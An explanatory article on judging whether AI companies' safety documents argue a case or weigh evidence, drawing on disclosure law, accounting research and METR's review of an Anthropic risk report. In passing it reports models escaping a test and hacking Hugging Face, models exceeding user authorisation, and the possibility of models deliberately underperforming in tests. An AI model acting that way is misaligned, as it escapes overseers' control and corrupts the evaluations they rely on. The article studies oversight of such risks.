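# How to Tell Advocacy from Analysis in AI Companies' Safety Documents

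## What AI companies publish about safety, and how advocacy differs from analysis

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, publish documents about how dangerous those models are. These cover risks such as help with biological weapons, automated hacking and models that escape human control. Outsiders depend on the documents because the companies run most of the tests and hold most of the results. Each company also benefits if the findings are reassuring. Readers therefore have to judge whether a document weighs the evidence or argues a case, usually with little information beyond the text.

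### System cards, safety frameworks and risk reports

A system card (some companies write "model card") is the report a company publishes with a new model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. Company staff write it, often with contributions from outside testers, and it supports the decision to release that model. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and came out on 17 November 2026, the day OpenAI launched them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached "High" for the ability to improve AI itself.

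System cards can be very long. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the chapter on dangerous-capability thresholds starts on page 71. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview runs to about 245 pages. Companies also publish them late in the process of deciding whether to deploy a model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for six weeks when Anthropic published the card.

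A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold, meaning a level of ability or risk at which the policy requires action. Examples include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which was first published in May 2024 and has since been revised. Frameworks are much shorter than system cards, usually a few dozen pages or fewer, and companies don't publish a new one with each model. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template the evaluation nonprofit wrote for a hypothetical developer, starts with how the developer identifies and analyses risks. A company commits to its framework in advance, then decides how to apply it when a model nears a threshold. For example, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* (July 2025) records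 that the company chose to treat the product as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards that the Preparedness Framework attaches to that level.

A risk report presents an argument about how much risk a company's models pose, usually covering several models. The name goes back to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. They avoided the established term "safety case" because it might imply that they were arguing for a level of risk fixed in advance, when they wanted to report the level they found. At the time, they knew of no comparable document from another leading developer.

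Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated February, was the first under the current version of the company's policy, and another followed in August. The February report is just over 100 pages long and covers all of Anthropic's models, including those it uses only internally. Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible", and gave the same rating to the risk that they help someone make known types of chemical or biological weapon. It rated the risk from automated research "very low", and the risk from novel weapons low "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic also concluded that its AI development and deployment to date, taken as a whole, pass "a societal cost-benefit test".

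### What the law makes companies publish

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year, which must publish a safety framework, comply with it and review it every year. The framework must cover ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of third-party assessors and risks from models in internal use. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

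Before or when it releases a new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent of third-party involvement. It can do this in a system card. California therefore requires a framework and something like a short system card, but not a public risk report. The closest equivalent is a summary of risks from internal use, which large developers send to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months by default. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests.

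The statute's definitions are narrow. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind. Losing control of a model counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI's models escaped a test in 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) wrote in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident.

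SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. A bill analysis for the California Assembly lists this exception among several changes that softened the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The signed law sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy allows and keep the unredacted text for five years.

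New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same subjects, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) sets out.

In the European Union the main text is a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta is not on the list. That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts as *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a framework and a "Model Report" for the EU's AI Office. The Model Report has to contain:

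- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored the tests;
- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

An outside reader would learn a great deal from such a report, but companies send it to the regulator. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) asks companies to publish summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. Companies may also remove sensitive commercial information. California's law requires them to publish the framework itself, apart from redactions, and a summary of the results. Neither text entitles the public to the underlying test data.

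### Advocacy and analysis

In advocacy, the writer has already settled on a conclusion and chooses evidence and wording to support it, whereas in analysis the conclusion depends on the evidence and the text shows how it could be wrong. Advocacy is not disreputable in itself. A barrister's closing speech does no harm because another barrister answers it and the jury knows it is advocacy, but a system card is published without a reply from an opposing side.

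A hypothetical company runs six tests of whether its new model could help someone attack a water plant. The model does badly in four and matches hired engineers in two. An advocate's system card describes only the four and concludes that the model gives attackers no meaningful help. An analyst's card reports all six, explains why the company still thinks the risk is low (perhaps the two tests left out the hardest step of an attack), and adds that the conclusion would change if the model passed a test that included that step. Both cards give the same verdict, but only the second includes the information a reader would need to dispute it.

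Outsiders can't see when the writer settled on the conclusion, so they have to look for signs of it in the text. The first sign is one-sided evidence, where the document gives the favourable results and omits or buries the others, as the advocate's card does. The second is missing scenarios. If the card covers only a stranger typing questions into a chatbot, its evidence may be complete for that case but miss the worse one, in which a thief copies the model and removes its safeguards. The third is unjustified certainty, where the wording is stronger than the evidence allows. For example, the card might state that the model "cannot" write working attack code because it failed in 20 attempts, but a model that succeeds one time in seven would still fail all 20 about 5% of the time.

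These signs can have innocent causes. A company may withhold a result because publishing it would help attackers, or an editor may have cut too much. The signs are reasons to examine a claim more closely, but they don't prove the writer was advocating.

Advocacy differs from lying, though the two are easy to confuse. A liar asserts something they believe to be false, whereas every sentence in the four-test card may be true. A document that looks like analysis can also contain lies. If the company lays out all six tests fairly but invents the score on the sixth, a reader checking for slant will find nothing, and only someone with access to the records could catch the false score.

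A slanted document can also reach a true conclusion. The model may really be useless to attackers for a reason none of the tests covered, in which case the four-test card is correct but still gives readers no good reason to believe it. A careful analyst can also put the chance of an accident at one in fifty and then see it happen. Finding advocacy therefore justifies giving the document less weight and relying on whatever else is known, but not concluding that the model is dangerous.

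Advocacy doesn't require bad intent. An engineer who has spent a year building a model's safety filter and believes in it might respond to a bad test result by suspecting the test, fixing it and running it again, but accept a good result without checking. She doesn't mean to deceive anyone, but the results that reach the card are still biased. A cynical executive who publishes every bad result because the lawyers insist may produce better analysis. Since SB 53 excuses statements that are both sincere and reasonable, much advocacy like the engineer's is probably lawful.

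Real safety documents mix advocacy and analysis, sometimes within a page. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model (the one that most reliably behaves as intended) "by essentially all available measures", then warned that its present methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems. The February 2026 risk report has a section on whether its findings could be wrong because the model deliberately underperformed in tests. Another section covers the benefits of Anthropic operating as a leading AI company, and the report's cost-benefit verdict relies on them. It makes more sense to judge such a document claim by claim than to label the whole document.

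### What pulls a company each way

A safety rating can cost a company money, because if a model crosses a threshold, the company may have to build safeguards, delay the release or restrict who can use the model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale largely because of its hacking ability and offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. It noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction.

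*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, with companies disclosing information and government bodies verifying it. Much of that evidence comes from the companies that the policy would bind, so a document that understates a risk can distort future laws as well as decisions about a single release. A company's position on regulation can also change quickly. Constantin reported that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face hack.

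Companies also use safety claims to sell their models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* launch page introduces "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and supports this with a new test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond what its users authorised. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The page states that Sol ran without production safeguards but doesn't state whether Astra did. Investors also want good results, since a model that can't ship earns nothing. Alarming results can help sales too, because buyers who read that a model is a dangerously good hacker also learn that it is a very good programmer. Companies in other industries face the same temptations, which accounting researchers have studied for decades.

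Companies also have reasons to be candid, the most obvious of which is legal liability. A company that misleads the public or breaks its own framework risks a lawsuit in California, and a frank system card could help its defence if a model later does harm. Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards regularly, remarks in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that much of their content has to be there "in case something goes wrong". The deterrent is weak, though, because the maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. Liability can also discourage disclosure. A commenter on the forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argues that the ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The required summaries ensure that companies disclose something, but not much.

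Reputational pressure on a company works best when outsiders can check its claims. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model, to match the latest version of the group's report. The pilot risk report came out with two written reviews, one internal and one by METR. Both sets of reviewers had seen unpublished evidence. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that both reviews endorsed the risk estimate but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. A company faces no such pressure over unfavourable results that no outsider has seen.

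SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on the risk of serious incidents and who report a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not reports to the press. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, so an employee may tell the state about a slanted system card without the card's readers ever finding out.

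## What research on corporate reporting has found about slanted disclosure

Listed companies have to describe their own performance to investors, and their managers, like AI developers, gain when readers are reassured. Economists have worked out when such companies will reveal bad news, and accounting researchers have measured how they word it. Unlike readers of system cards, the accounting researchers can compare a company's words with its results, because its audited profits are eventually published.

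### Why silence doesn't always give a company away

Two 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, showed that companies will end up revealing the quality of their products, even when it is poor, if they know that quality, can prove it at no cost and cannot lie. Suppose the quality of many companies' products is spread evenly between 0 and 100. If buyers know nothing about a silent company, they value its product at the average, 50, so every company above 50 does better by disclosing. Once those companies have disclosed, the silent ones average 25, so companies above 25 disclose too, and so on down, in a process economists call unravelling. In the end, every company except the very worst gains by disclosing, and buyers assume that a silent company has the lowest possible quality.

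If AI companies behaved this way, one-sided evidence would do little harm. Readers could treat every missing test as a failed one, and companies would publish every result to avoid that assumption.

Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that unravelling stops early when disclosure costs something. Say it costs 10, and that companies below some quality *t* stay silent. Buyers then value a silent company at *t*/2. A company of quality exactly *t* gets *t* − 10 if it discloses and *t*/2 if it doesn't, and it has no preference when the two are equal:

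*t* − 10 = *t*/2, so *t* = 20.

Companies of quality above 20 disclose, while the rest stay silent and are all valued by buyers at 10. A company of quality 18 would be left with 8 after paying 10 to disclose, so it does better by staying silent. Buyers are right on average but can't tell a company of quality 18 from one of quality 2. If disclosure cost 20, every company below 40 would stay silent and buyers would value the silent ones at 20. Readers therefore judge silence less harshly when they believe disclosure is expensive, which gives companies a reason to stress the expense. An AI company that discloses might give away a trade secret or a detail that would help an attacker.

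Ronald Dye, in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), found another obstacle that applies even when disclosure is free: readers may not know whether the company has the information at all. Suppose that half the companies never tested their product and can't prove that they didn't. The silent companies then include both untested ones, whose quality averages 50, and tested ones with poor results. Buyers value a silent company at the average of this mixture, about 41, so every tested company below 41 stays silent. If 90% of companies have run the test, the cut-off falls to about 24.

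Dye's obstacle may matter more for AI than Verrecchia's. When a system card gives no result for some kind of attack, a reader usually can't tell whether the model did badly or nobody ran the test. Requiring companies to list every test they ran, even without the scores, would remove much of the uncertainty that lets them withhold bad results.

Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) point out in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* that these models assume companies can withhold information but can't give false information. The models also treat disclosure as a choice between speaking and staying silent, but real companies can also publish a bad result in a form that few people will notice or understand.

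### Whether bad news comes in harder prose

In the United States, listed companies file an annual report called a 10-K with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator. Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, scored 55,719 of these reports with the Fog Index, a formula for the years of schooling a reader needs:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables).

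A text with 20-word sentences in which 15% of the words are long scores 14, and a score of 18 or higher counts as unreadable. The average 10-K scored 19.4, while editorials in the *Wall Street Journal* averaged 15.2.

Companies with lower earnings filed longer and foggier reports, but the effect was tiny. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of earnings lowered the Fog score by about 0.05, when the standard deviation between reports was 1.4. Li's more useful finding was that, among profitable companies, those with foggier reports saw their profits fade faster in the following years. The difference was about as large as the one associated with accruals (the part of reported profit that hasn't yet arrived as cash), an established warning sign. Among loss-making companies, those with lasting losses didn't write more obscurely than those about to recover.

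Managers may have used difficult prose to hide that a good year wouldn't last, but a temporary profit may also be harder to explain than a steady one. Li tried to separate the two explanations by looking at executives with many unexercised share options, who gain if bad news arrives late. The pattern was stronger at their companies, which favours the hiding explanation. But readability didn't predict share returns over the next four years, so investors don't seem to have been fooled, and Li concluded that what managers gained from complexity "remains a puzzle".

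Bloomfield (2008) weighed several competing explanations for the findings in Li's paper. A later review, *The Fog Index in Accounting Research Contributions and Challenges*, concludes that researchers still struggle to separate difficult wording from a difficult business. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald argued in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) that the Fog Index suits company filings badly, partly because any investor knows many of the words it counts as complex. They found that a filing's file size was a better measure of readability.

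The same objection applies to AI documents, where words like "capability", "evaluation" and "cybersecurity" would raise the score of even the most honest system card. Length is no better a sign of slant. Li treated long reports as a possible deterrent to readers but acknowledged that length also reflects how much a company discloses. Marking down long system cards would therefore penalise the companies that publish the most.

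Li also checked the reports for verbal signs of lying. Psychologists had found that people telling the truth use more first-person pronouns and more words like "except" and "without", because liars find it hard to keep such distinctions straight. If struggling companies were hiding something, their reports should have contained fewer of these words, but they contained more. A team of managers and lawyers writes an annual report, and system cards also have many authors, so there is little reason to expect either to resemble one person's lie.

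### Whether optimistic wording informs or misleads

A computer can also score tone, usually by counting positive and negative words, but the result depends heavily on the word list. Finance researchers had often used a Harvard list of negative words compiled for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, tested it on 50,115 annual reports and judged that 73.8% of the "negative" words it picked up weren't negative in finance. "Tax" and "cost" merely describe a business, and "vice" usually appears as part of "vice-president". In Coeur d'Alene Mines' 1999 report, the word "mine" accounted for over a quarter of the supposedly negative words.

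They compiled a replacement list of 2,337 words, leaving out terms like these and adding others such as "misstatement" and "felony". Companies whose reports contained more of the new words tended to have lower share returns in the days around filing. The correlation was only −0.021, a faint pattern across tens of thousands of reports that is almost no help in judging any one of them. In *The Use of Word Lists in Textual Analysis* (2015), the same pair examined Diction, a widely used commercial program. They estimated that it misclassified about 83% of the words it counted as optimistic and 70% of those it counted as pessimistic. Its optimistic words included "security", "power" and "authority".

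All these lists would fail again on AI documents. The finance list counts "critical" as a negative word, but OpenAI uses it to name a threshold. Negation is a bigger problem. Loughran and McDonald didn't adjust for negated bad words, because companies rarely report good news by writing that they were "not downgraded". System cards often do report good news this way, by saying that the model did not help with a weapon or that testers found no sign of sabotage. A program that counts "weapon" and "sabotage" as negative words would therefore rate the most reassuring pages as the most negative.

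Even with a perfect word list, counting positive and negative words can't distinguish hype from a good year. Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, measured tone as positive words minus negative words, divided by total words, in 14,475 annual earnings press releases from 1997 to 2007. To account for each company's circumstances, they then predicted the release's tone from thirteen facts about the company, including its profit, size, share-price swings and analysts' forecasts. They subtracted the predicted tone from the actual tone and called the result abnormal tone. If a release is predicted to have five more positive than negative words per thousand, and it has fifteen more, its abnormal tone is ten per thousand.

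Abnormally positive releases preceded lower earnings and cash flow in each of the next three years. Share prices rose when the releases came out and lost ground over the following two quarters, which suggests that the wording misled investors for a while. Abnormal tone was also higher at companies that:

- had only just met or beaten an earnings target;
- later had to restate their accounts;
- went on to issue shares or buy another company.

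It was lower around grants of share options to chief executives, who benefit from a low share price on the day of the grant.

The method predicts tone poorly. The thirteen facts explained only 4.41% of the variation, so "abnormal" tone is nearly the same as overall tone. It includes house style, chance, and managers' honest use of information they couldn't yet put in the accounts. Random noise would tend to blur the pattern rather than create it, so the averages are still informative, but a single company's score means very little.

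Other researchers have found the opposite. Doris Merkl-Davies and Niamh Brennan, in their review *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* (2007), sorted the field by whether researchers see such writing as extra information for investors or as "impression management". In support of the information view, Davis, Piger and Sedor's *Beyond the Numbers* studied about 24,000 earnings press releases and found that optimistic language tended to precede better performance. Some of Li's evidence also supports this view. Profits tended to last longer, and losses to fade sooner, at companies whose management discussions used more positive words.

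The adjustment for the thirteen facts removes too little to explain much of this disagreement. The word lists may explain more. Davis and colleagues used Diction, which Loughran and McDonald consider unfit for the purpose, while Huang and colleagues used the Loughran–McDonald list and got broadly similar results with two other lists. The samples also differed, since one used quarterly releases and the other annual releases. Some managers probably use cheerful language to pass on good news and others to cover up bad news, in which case the average depends on which companies are in the sample.

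A reader therefore can't conclude much from an upbeat tone alone. The evidence about incentives is more useful, because tone was more positive or more negative depending on what managers stood to gain. So it helps to ask what an AI company needed when it published a document, such as permission to release a model, a new investment round or a gentler law.

### Specific warnings and boilerplate

Since 2005 the SEC has required companies to describe their main risks in a separate section of the annual report. Investors have long complained that these sections are boilerplate, stock phrases that would fit any company. After the financial crisis, an SEC reviewer criticised the building-materials firm Eagle Materials for warning that market conditions might affect its pension fund, calling the statement "too broad and generic".

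Hope and colleagues measured how specific companies' risk sections were. They used a program to count the names of people, places and organisations, percentages, sums of money, dates and times in each section, then divided the total by the number of words. A company that says it relies on Microsoft for supplies in China therefore scores higher than one that says it relies on a supplier in one of its regions. The sections averaged about five specific items per hundred words. As a check, accounting students rated 95 of the sections for specificity, and their ratings correlated moderately with the program's scores (0.51).

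Across 14,865 company-years between 2006 and 2011, Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more, up or down, in the three days around filing when the risk section was more specific. The effect was small, with an increase of one standard deviation in specificity adding 0.08 percentage points to a typical move of about 4%. To check whether companies with more specific risk sections simply had more volatile share prices, they ​applied each company's 2006 specificity score to its reports from 2001 to 2004, before risk sections were required, and the effect disappeared.

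They also studied 627 sets of valuations by Morgan Stanley analysts, who had to give an optimistic and a pessimistic figure alongside their central one. A wide gap between the two should mean that the central figure could be badly wrong. Wider gaps did go with larger errors for companies with highly specific risk sections, but there was no reliable link for companies with vague ones. Specific warnings seem to have helped analysts judge how unsure they ought to be, and readers want the same help from a risk report. However, the sample was small and came from one bank.

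Companies can be vague because they want to keep secrets from competitors. Those that spent heavily on research, and so had more to lose to competitors, wrote less specific risk sections, which is consistent with Verrecchia's model. AI developers are research companies with a great deal to protect, so a vague passage in a system card may reflect secrecy more than slant, though it leaves readers just as uninformed.

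The amount of warning in a document is harder to interpret. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (Campbell, Chen, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2014) found that riskier companies listed more risks and gave more space to the kinds they actually faced, so the sections are informative. But *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) points out that the warnings may give a company legal protection if its forecasts turn out wrong. A lawyer might therefore add a risk to the list whether or not anyone at the company worries about it. Similarly, an AI company loses nothing by writing that its models "may behave in unexpected ways", and the sentence may later help it in court.

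The program that measures specificity counts a date or a place name whether or not it matters, so a company could raise its score by mentioning where its head office is. The program also can't detect omissions, so a system card that reports four favourable tests to two decimal places and leaves out two unfavourable ones would score very well.

### Selective environmental reporting

Research on greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look greener than it is, comes closer to measuring omission. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) studied 4,750 public companies in 45 countries from 2004 to 2007. It compared the share of relevant environmental indicators that each company disclosed with the share of its environmental damage that those indicators covered. If a company reports eight of ten indicators, but the missing two account for 60% of its damage,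 it has disclosed 80% of the indicators but only 40% of the damage. The 40-point gap measures how selective the company was.

Marquis and colleagues found that companies that did more environmental damage were less selective about what they disclosed, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny and stronger international expectations. They think this is because more people watch heavy polluters, so a flattering selection is more likely to backfire. They didn't run an experiment, and companies under scrutiny may differ in other ways. If they are right, though, slanted disclosure may be a greater danger at AI companies that few people watch than at those whose documents attract the most criticism.

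The method works only because someone other than the company estimates the damage. Without that estimate, the two missing indicators would look like a minor gap in an otherwise thorough report. A reader of AI documents would similarly need a weighted list of dangers from someone other than the developer.

Greenwashing researchers have also replaced word counts with language models. For *Cheap Talk and Cherry-Picking* (2022), Julia Bingler and colleagues trained a model called ClimateBERT on thousands of sentences from climate-risk disclosures. It sorts text under the four headings of a voluntary reporting scheme, the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. Describing which committee oversees climate risk is easier for a company than publishing a target it might miss. Bingler and colleagues applied the model to companies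 that had publicly endorsed the scheme and found that they reported mainly on the subjects that mattered least to investors. They concluded that the endorsements were mostly "cheap talk".

A program like this can read far more reports than any person and, unlike a word list, takes account of context. But it identifies only a passage's topic, so it counts a false emissions figure as disclosure under "metrics and targets". In later work on more than 14,000 annual reports, the same researchers measured how many climate commitments were vague, and found that companies with vaguer commitments later had faster-growing emissions and worse press. This is better evidence because it checks the wording against emissions, which are outside the text.

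### Which methods carry over to AI documents

The tone regression is the hardest method to apply to AI companies' safety documents because there are so few of them. Huang and colleagues had data on about 1,300 companies a year, from which they estimated fourteen numbers for each year. If five AI companies each published six system cards a year, there would be only thirty documents, and those from the same company would share authors and templates.

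Accounting rules and auditors constrain the profit figure that a press release describes, so a researcher can check whether the wording fits the facts. A larger sample wouldn't provide a similar benchmark for AI safety documents, because an AI company usually chooses, runs and scores the tests itself. If it picks easy tests, the model will pass them, and cheerful wording will match the published results.

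Accounting researchers could check their measures against the next year's profits or a restatement of past ones, but there is usually no such outcome for AI companies' safety documents. When a company rates the risk of catastrophe from its models as very low, several years without one prove little, because there would probably have been none even if the true risk were ten times higher. Narrower claims, such as that a filter blocks a certain kind of request, are easier to disprove. Incidents like the Hugging Face hack also provide some evidence, but there are too few to show which kinds of wording go with hidden problems.

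Comparing two pieces of writing by the same company avoids some of these difficulties. In Li's data, the link between low earnings and hard-to-read prose was more than three times as strong in the section where managers discuss the results as in the whole report. Huang and colleagues cite work by Angela Davis and Isho Tama-Sweet, who found that managers with strong incentives were more pessimistic in that section than in the press release, which gets more attention from investors. A reader can similarly compare a model's launch page with its system card, or the card's summary with its results chapters. The underlying facts are the same, so they can't explain a difference in tone, although the intended audience might.

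Specificity is also still a useful sign, as long as a person judges it. For each important claim, a reader can check whether the company names the test, gives the number of attempts and the score, and says what it compared the model with. "The model solved 3 of 20 tasks that trained engineers finish in a day" gives outsiders something to dispute, unlike "the model showed limited capability." A reader can check this in a single document, without comparing it to other companies' documents. Counting hedges such as "may" and "possibly" is less straightforward, because honest writers need them too.

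Neither check reveals what the company left out, and the obstacle Dye described is hard to remove from outside. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with rules that make AI companies disclose their training data. Outsiders have some ways to check that disclosed data went into a model, but confirming that the company disclosed everything is much harder because they would have to know what to look for. Likewise, someone with access to a model can rerun a published test but can't discover an unpublished one. Medical researchers face the same problem with unreported trials and have had some success with public registers.

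Any automatic score also becomes less useful once companies know about it. Loughran and McDonald made their word lists long because managers who knew of a short list of damaging words would avoid those words. AI companies could do this unusually easily, by having their own models redraft a system card until it scored well. Such scores are safer for choosing which passages to read closely than for judging the document.

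## Checking whether the evidence supports each claim

To judge whether a document's argument works, a reader has to take one claim at a time, work out what conditions must be met for it to be true, and check whether the company's evidence shows that they are met. This doesn't require access to the model, but it is slow, so it makes sense to start with the claims behind a release decision or an overall risk rating.

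### Taking a claim apart

A claim is one statement about safety that a reader can check separately. A sentence often contains several. "Testing confirmed that our safeguards keep the risk low" makes one claim about what the tests measured, another about how well the safeguards work, and a third about how much risk remains.

*A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) suggests looking for each claim's subject, the conditions under which it applies, the threat model (how harm could occur), the threshold, the evidence and the decision that follows. If one of these is missing, outsiders may be unable to test the claim. For example, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to provide information about test results for major deployments. Samadi points out that OpenAI partly decides which deployments are major, so an outsider would struggle to show that it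 had broken the promise.

It also helps to separate measurements, such as "the model refuses 94% of harmful prompts", from judgements that go beyond any result, such as "the model is safe enough to release". *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) finds that the judgements matter most to regulators but are the hardest to reproduce. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require authors to list every safety claim with its scope and the materials needed to check it. Readers of a system card usually have to make that list themselves.

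The next step is to write down the premises that connect the measurement to the judgement. Suppose a company reports that its model failed 18 of 20 hacking tasks and concludes that it poses little danger. The conclusion depends on several things the company may not have mentioned:

- the tasks resemble real attacks;
- the model did as well as it could;
- attackers couldn't get better results with their own tools;
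- the two tasks it passed don't matter.

The reader then matches the company's evidence to each premise. Some premises will have none, which isn't always a fault, because obvious premises don't need evidence.

Finally, the reader checks whether the conclusion would still hold if the evidence had a different explanation. For example, the model may have failed most of the tasks because the testing software kept cutting it off. The company's conclusion may still hold if specialists it recruited also tried to carry out attacks with the model and failed, but it loses its support if the 20 tasks are the only evidence. The alternative explanation has to be one that a well-informed person would take seriously, because a hostile reader can invent a far-fetched one for anything.

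### Anthropic's case on automated research

METR applied much the same method to five pages of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The pages concern the danger that AI could automate scientific research and speed it up enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or to let AI systems with dangerous goals cause a catastrophe. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, and for its weaker ones. It argued that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate research.

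Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal research set. On another set, Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 would rule out equivalence, and the model scored 0.613. It did worse on a hard set of software problems, solving about 21 of 45 on average. Anthropic had acknowledged the difficulty two weeks before the new policy took effect, writing on its policy page that ruling out the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026).

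The argument therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies gaps in three of the premises that the "very low" rating needs:

| Premise | Anthropic's main evidence | METR's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 can't fully automate AI research | The staff survey | The survey can't show that the chance is very low |
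| AI research gives early warning of automation in other dangerous fields | Anthropic understands AI research best | Probably true, but it needs an explicit argument and ideally data |
| Only full automation would be dangerous | A "low confidence" estimate that progress had been steady | A model that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction could still speed up progress enormously |

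METR assessed each major claim on three dimensions. "Adequacy of information" is whether the company explains its evidence clearly or leaves ambiguities it could easily resolve. "Analytical rigor" is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the company is realistic about how strong its case is. "Agreement with claim" is whether METR believes the claim after considering evidence from any source.

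The name "adequacy of information" is a little misleading, because a company can describe weak evidence clearly. In its updated review, METR found the information behind the "very low" rating sufficient but judged the evidence "inadequate to establish" that rating.

If reviewers judge a conclusion separately from the argument for it, they can accept the conclusion while rejecting the argument. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and that the overall risk was very low, but it was uncertain whether a model's inability to fully automate research is enough to make the risk low.

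### What 16 answers could show

Anthropic asked the 16 staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

If all 16 thought the chance was 1%, they would all choose the lowest answer, and Anthropic would report that nobody thought the model met the threshold. The same would happen if they all thought the chance was 40%. A rating of "very low" might be justified for a 1% chance of replacing researchers within three months, but not for a 40% chance.

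A result favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. This result is equally likely whether staff put the chance of replacement at 1% or 40%, so it doesn't favour either figure. It does count against most staff having thought replacement more likely than not. The survey therefore supports "probably can't", which is weaker than the "almost certainly can't" that the risk rating needed. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting staff give any percentage.

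The first round of answers was also less reassuring than the published result. Three people thought the model could probably reach the threshold within three months, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

Anthropic could reasonably ask people whether they had misread a question, but it followed up only with those whose answers implied more risk. Anyone who had mistakenly chosen the lowest answer had no chance to correct it. Staff may also find it harder to give a worrying answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of the follow-ups and found no sign of strong pressure, so it counted this as a minor problem.

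One of the five participants never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", yet the risk report stated that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." METR proposed more accurate wording, which said that one participant didn't directly answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups. Two months earlier, METR had also written that all five changed their answers to negative ones. Readers could not have learned about the missing answer from the public documents alone.

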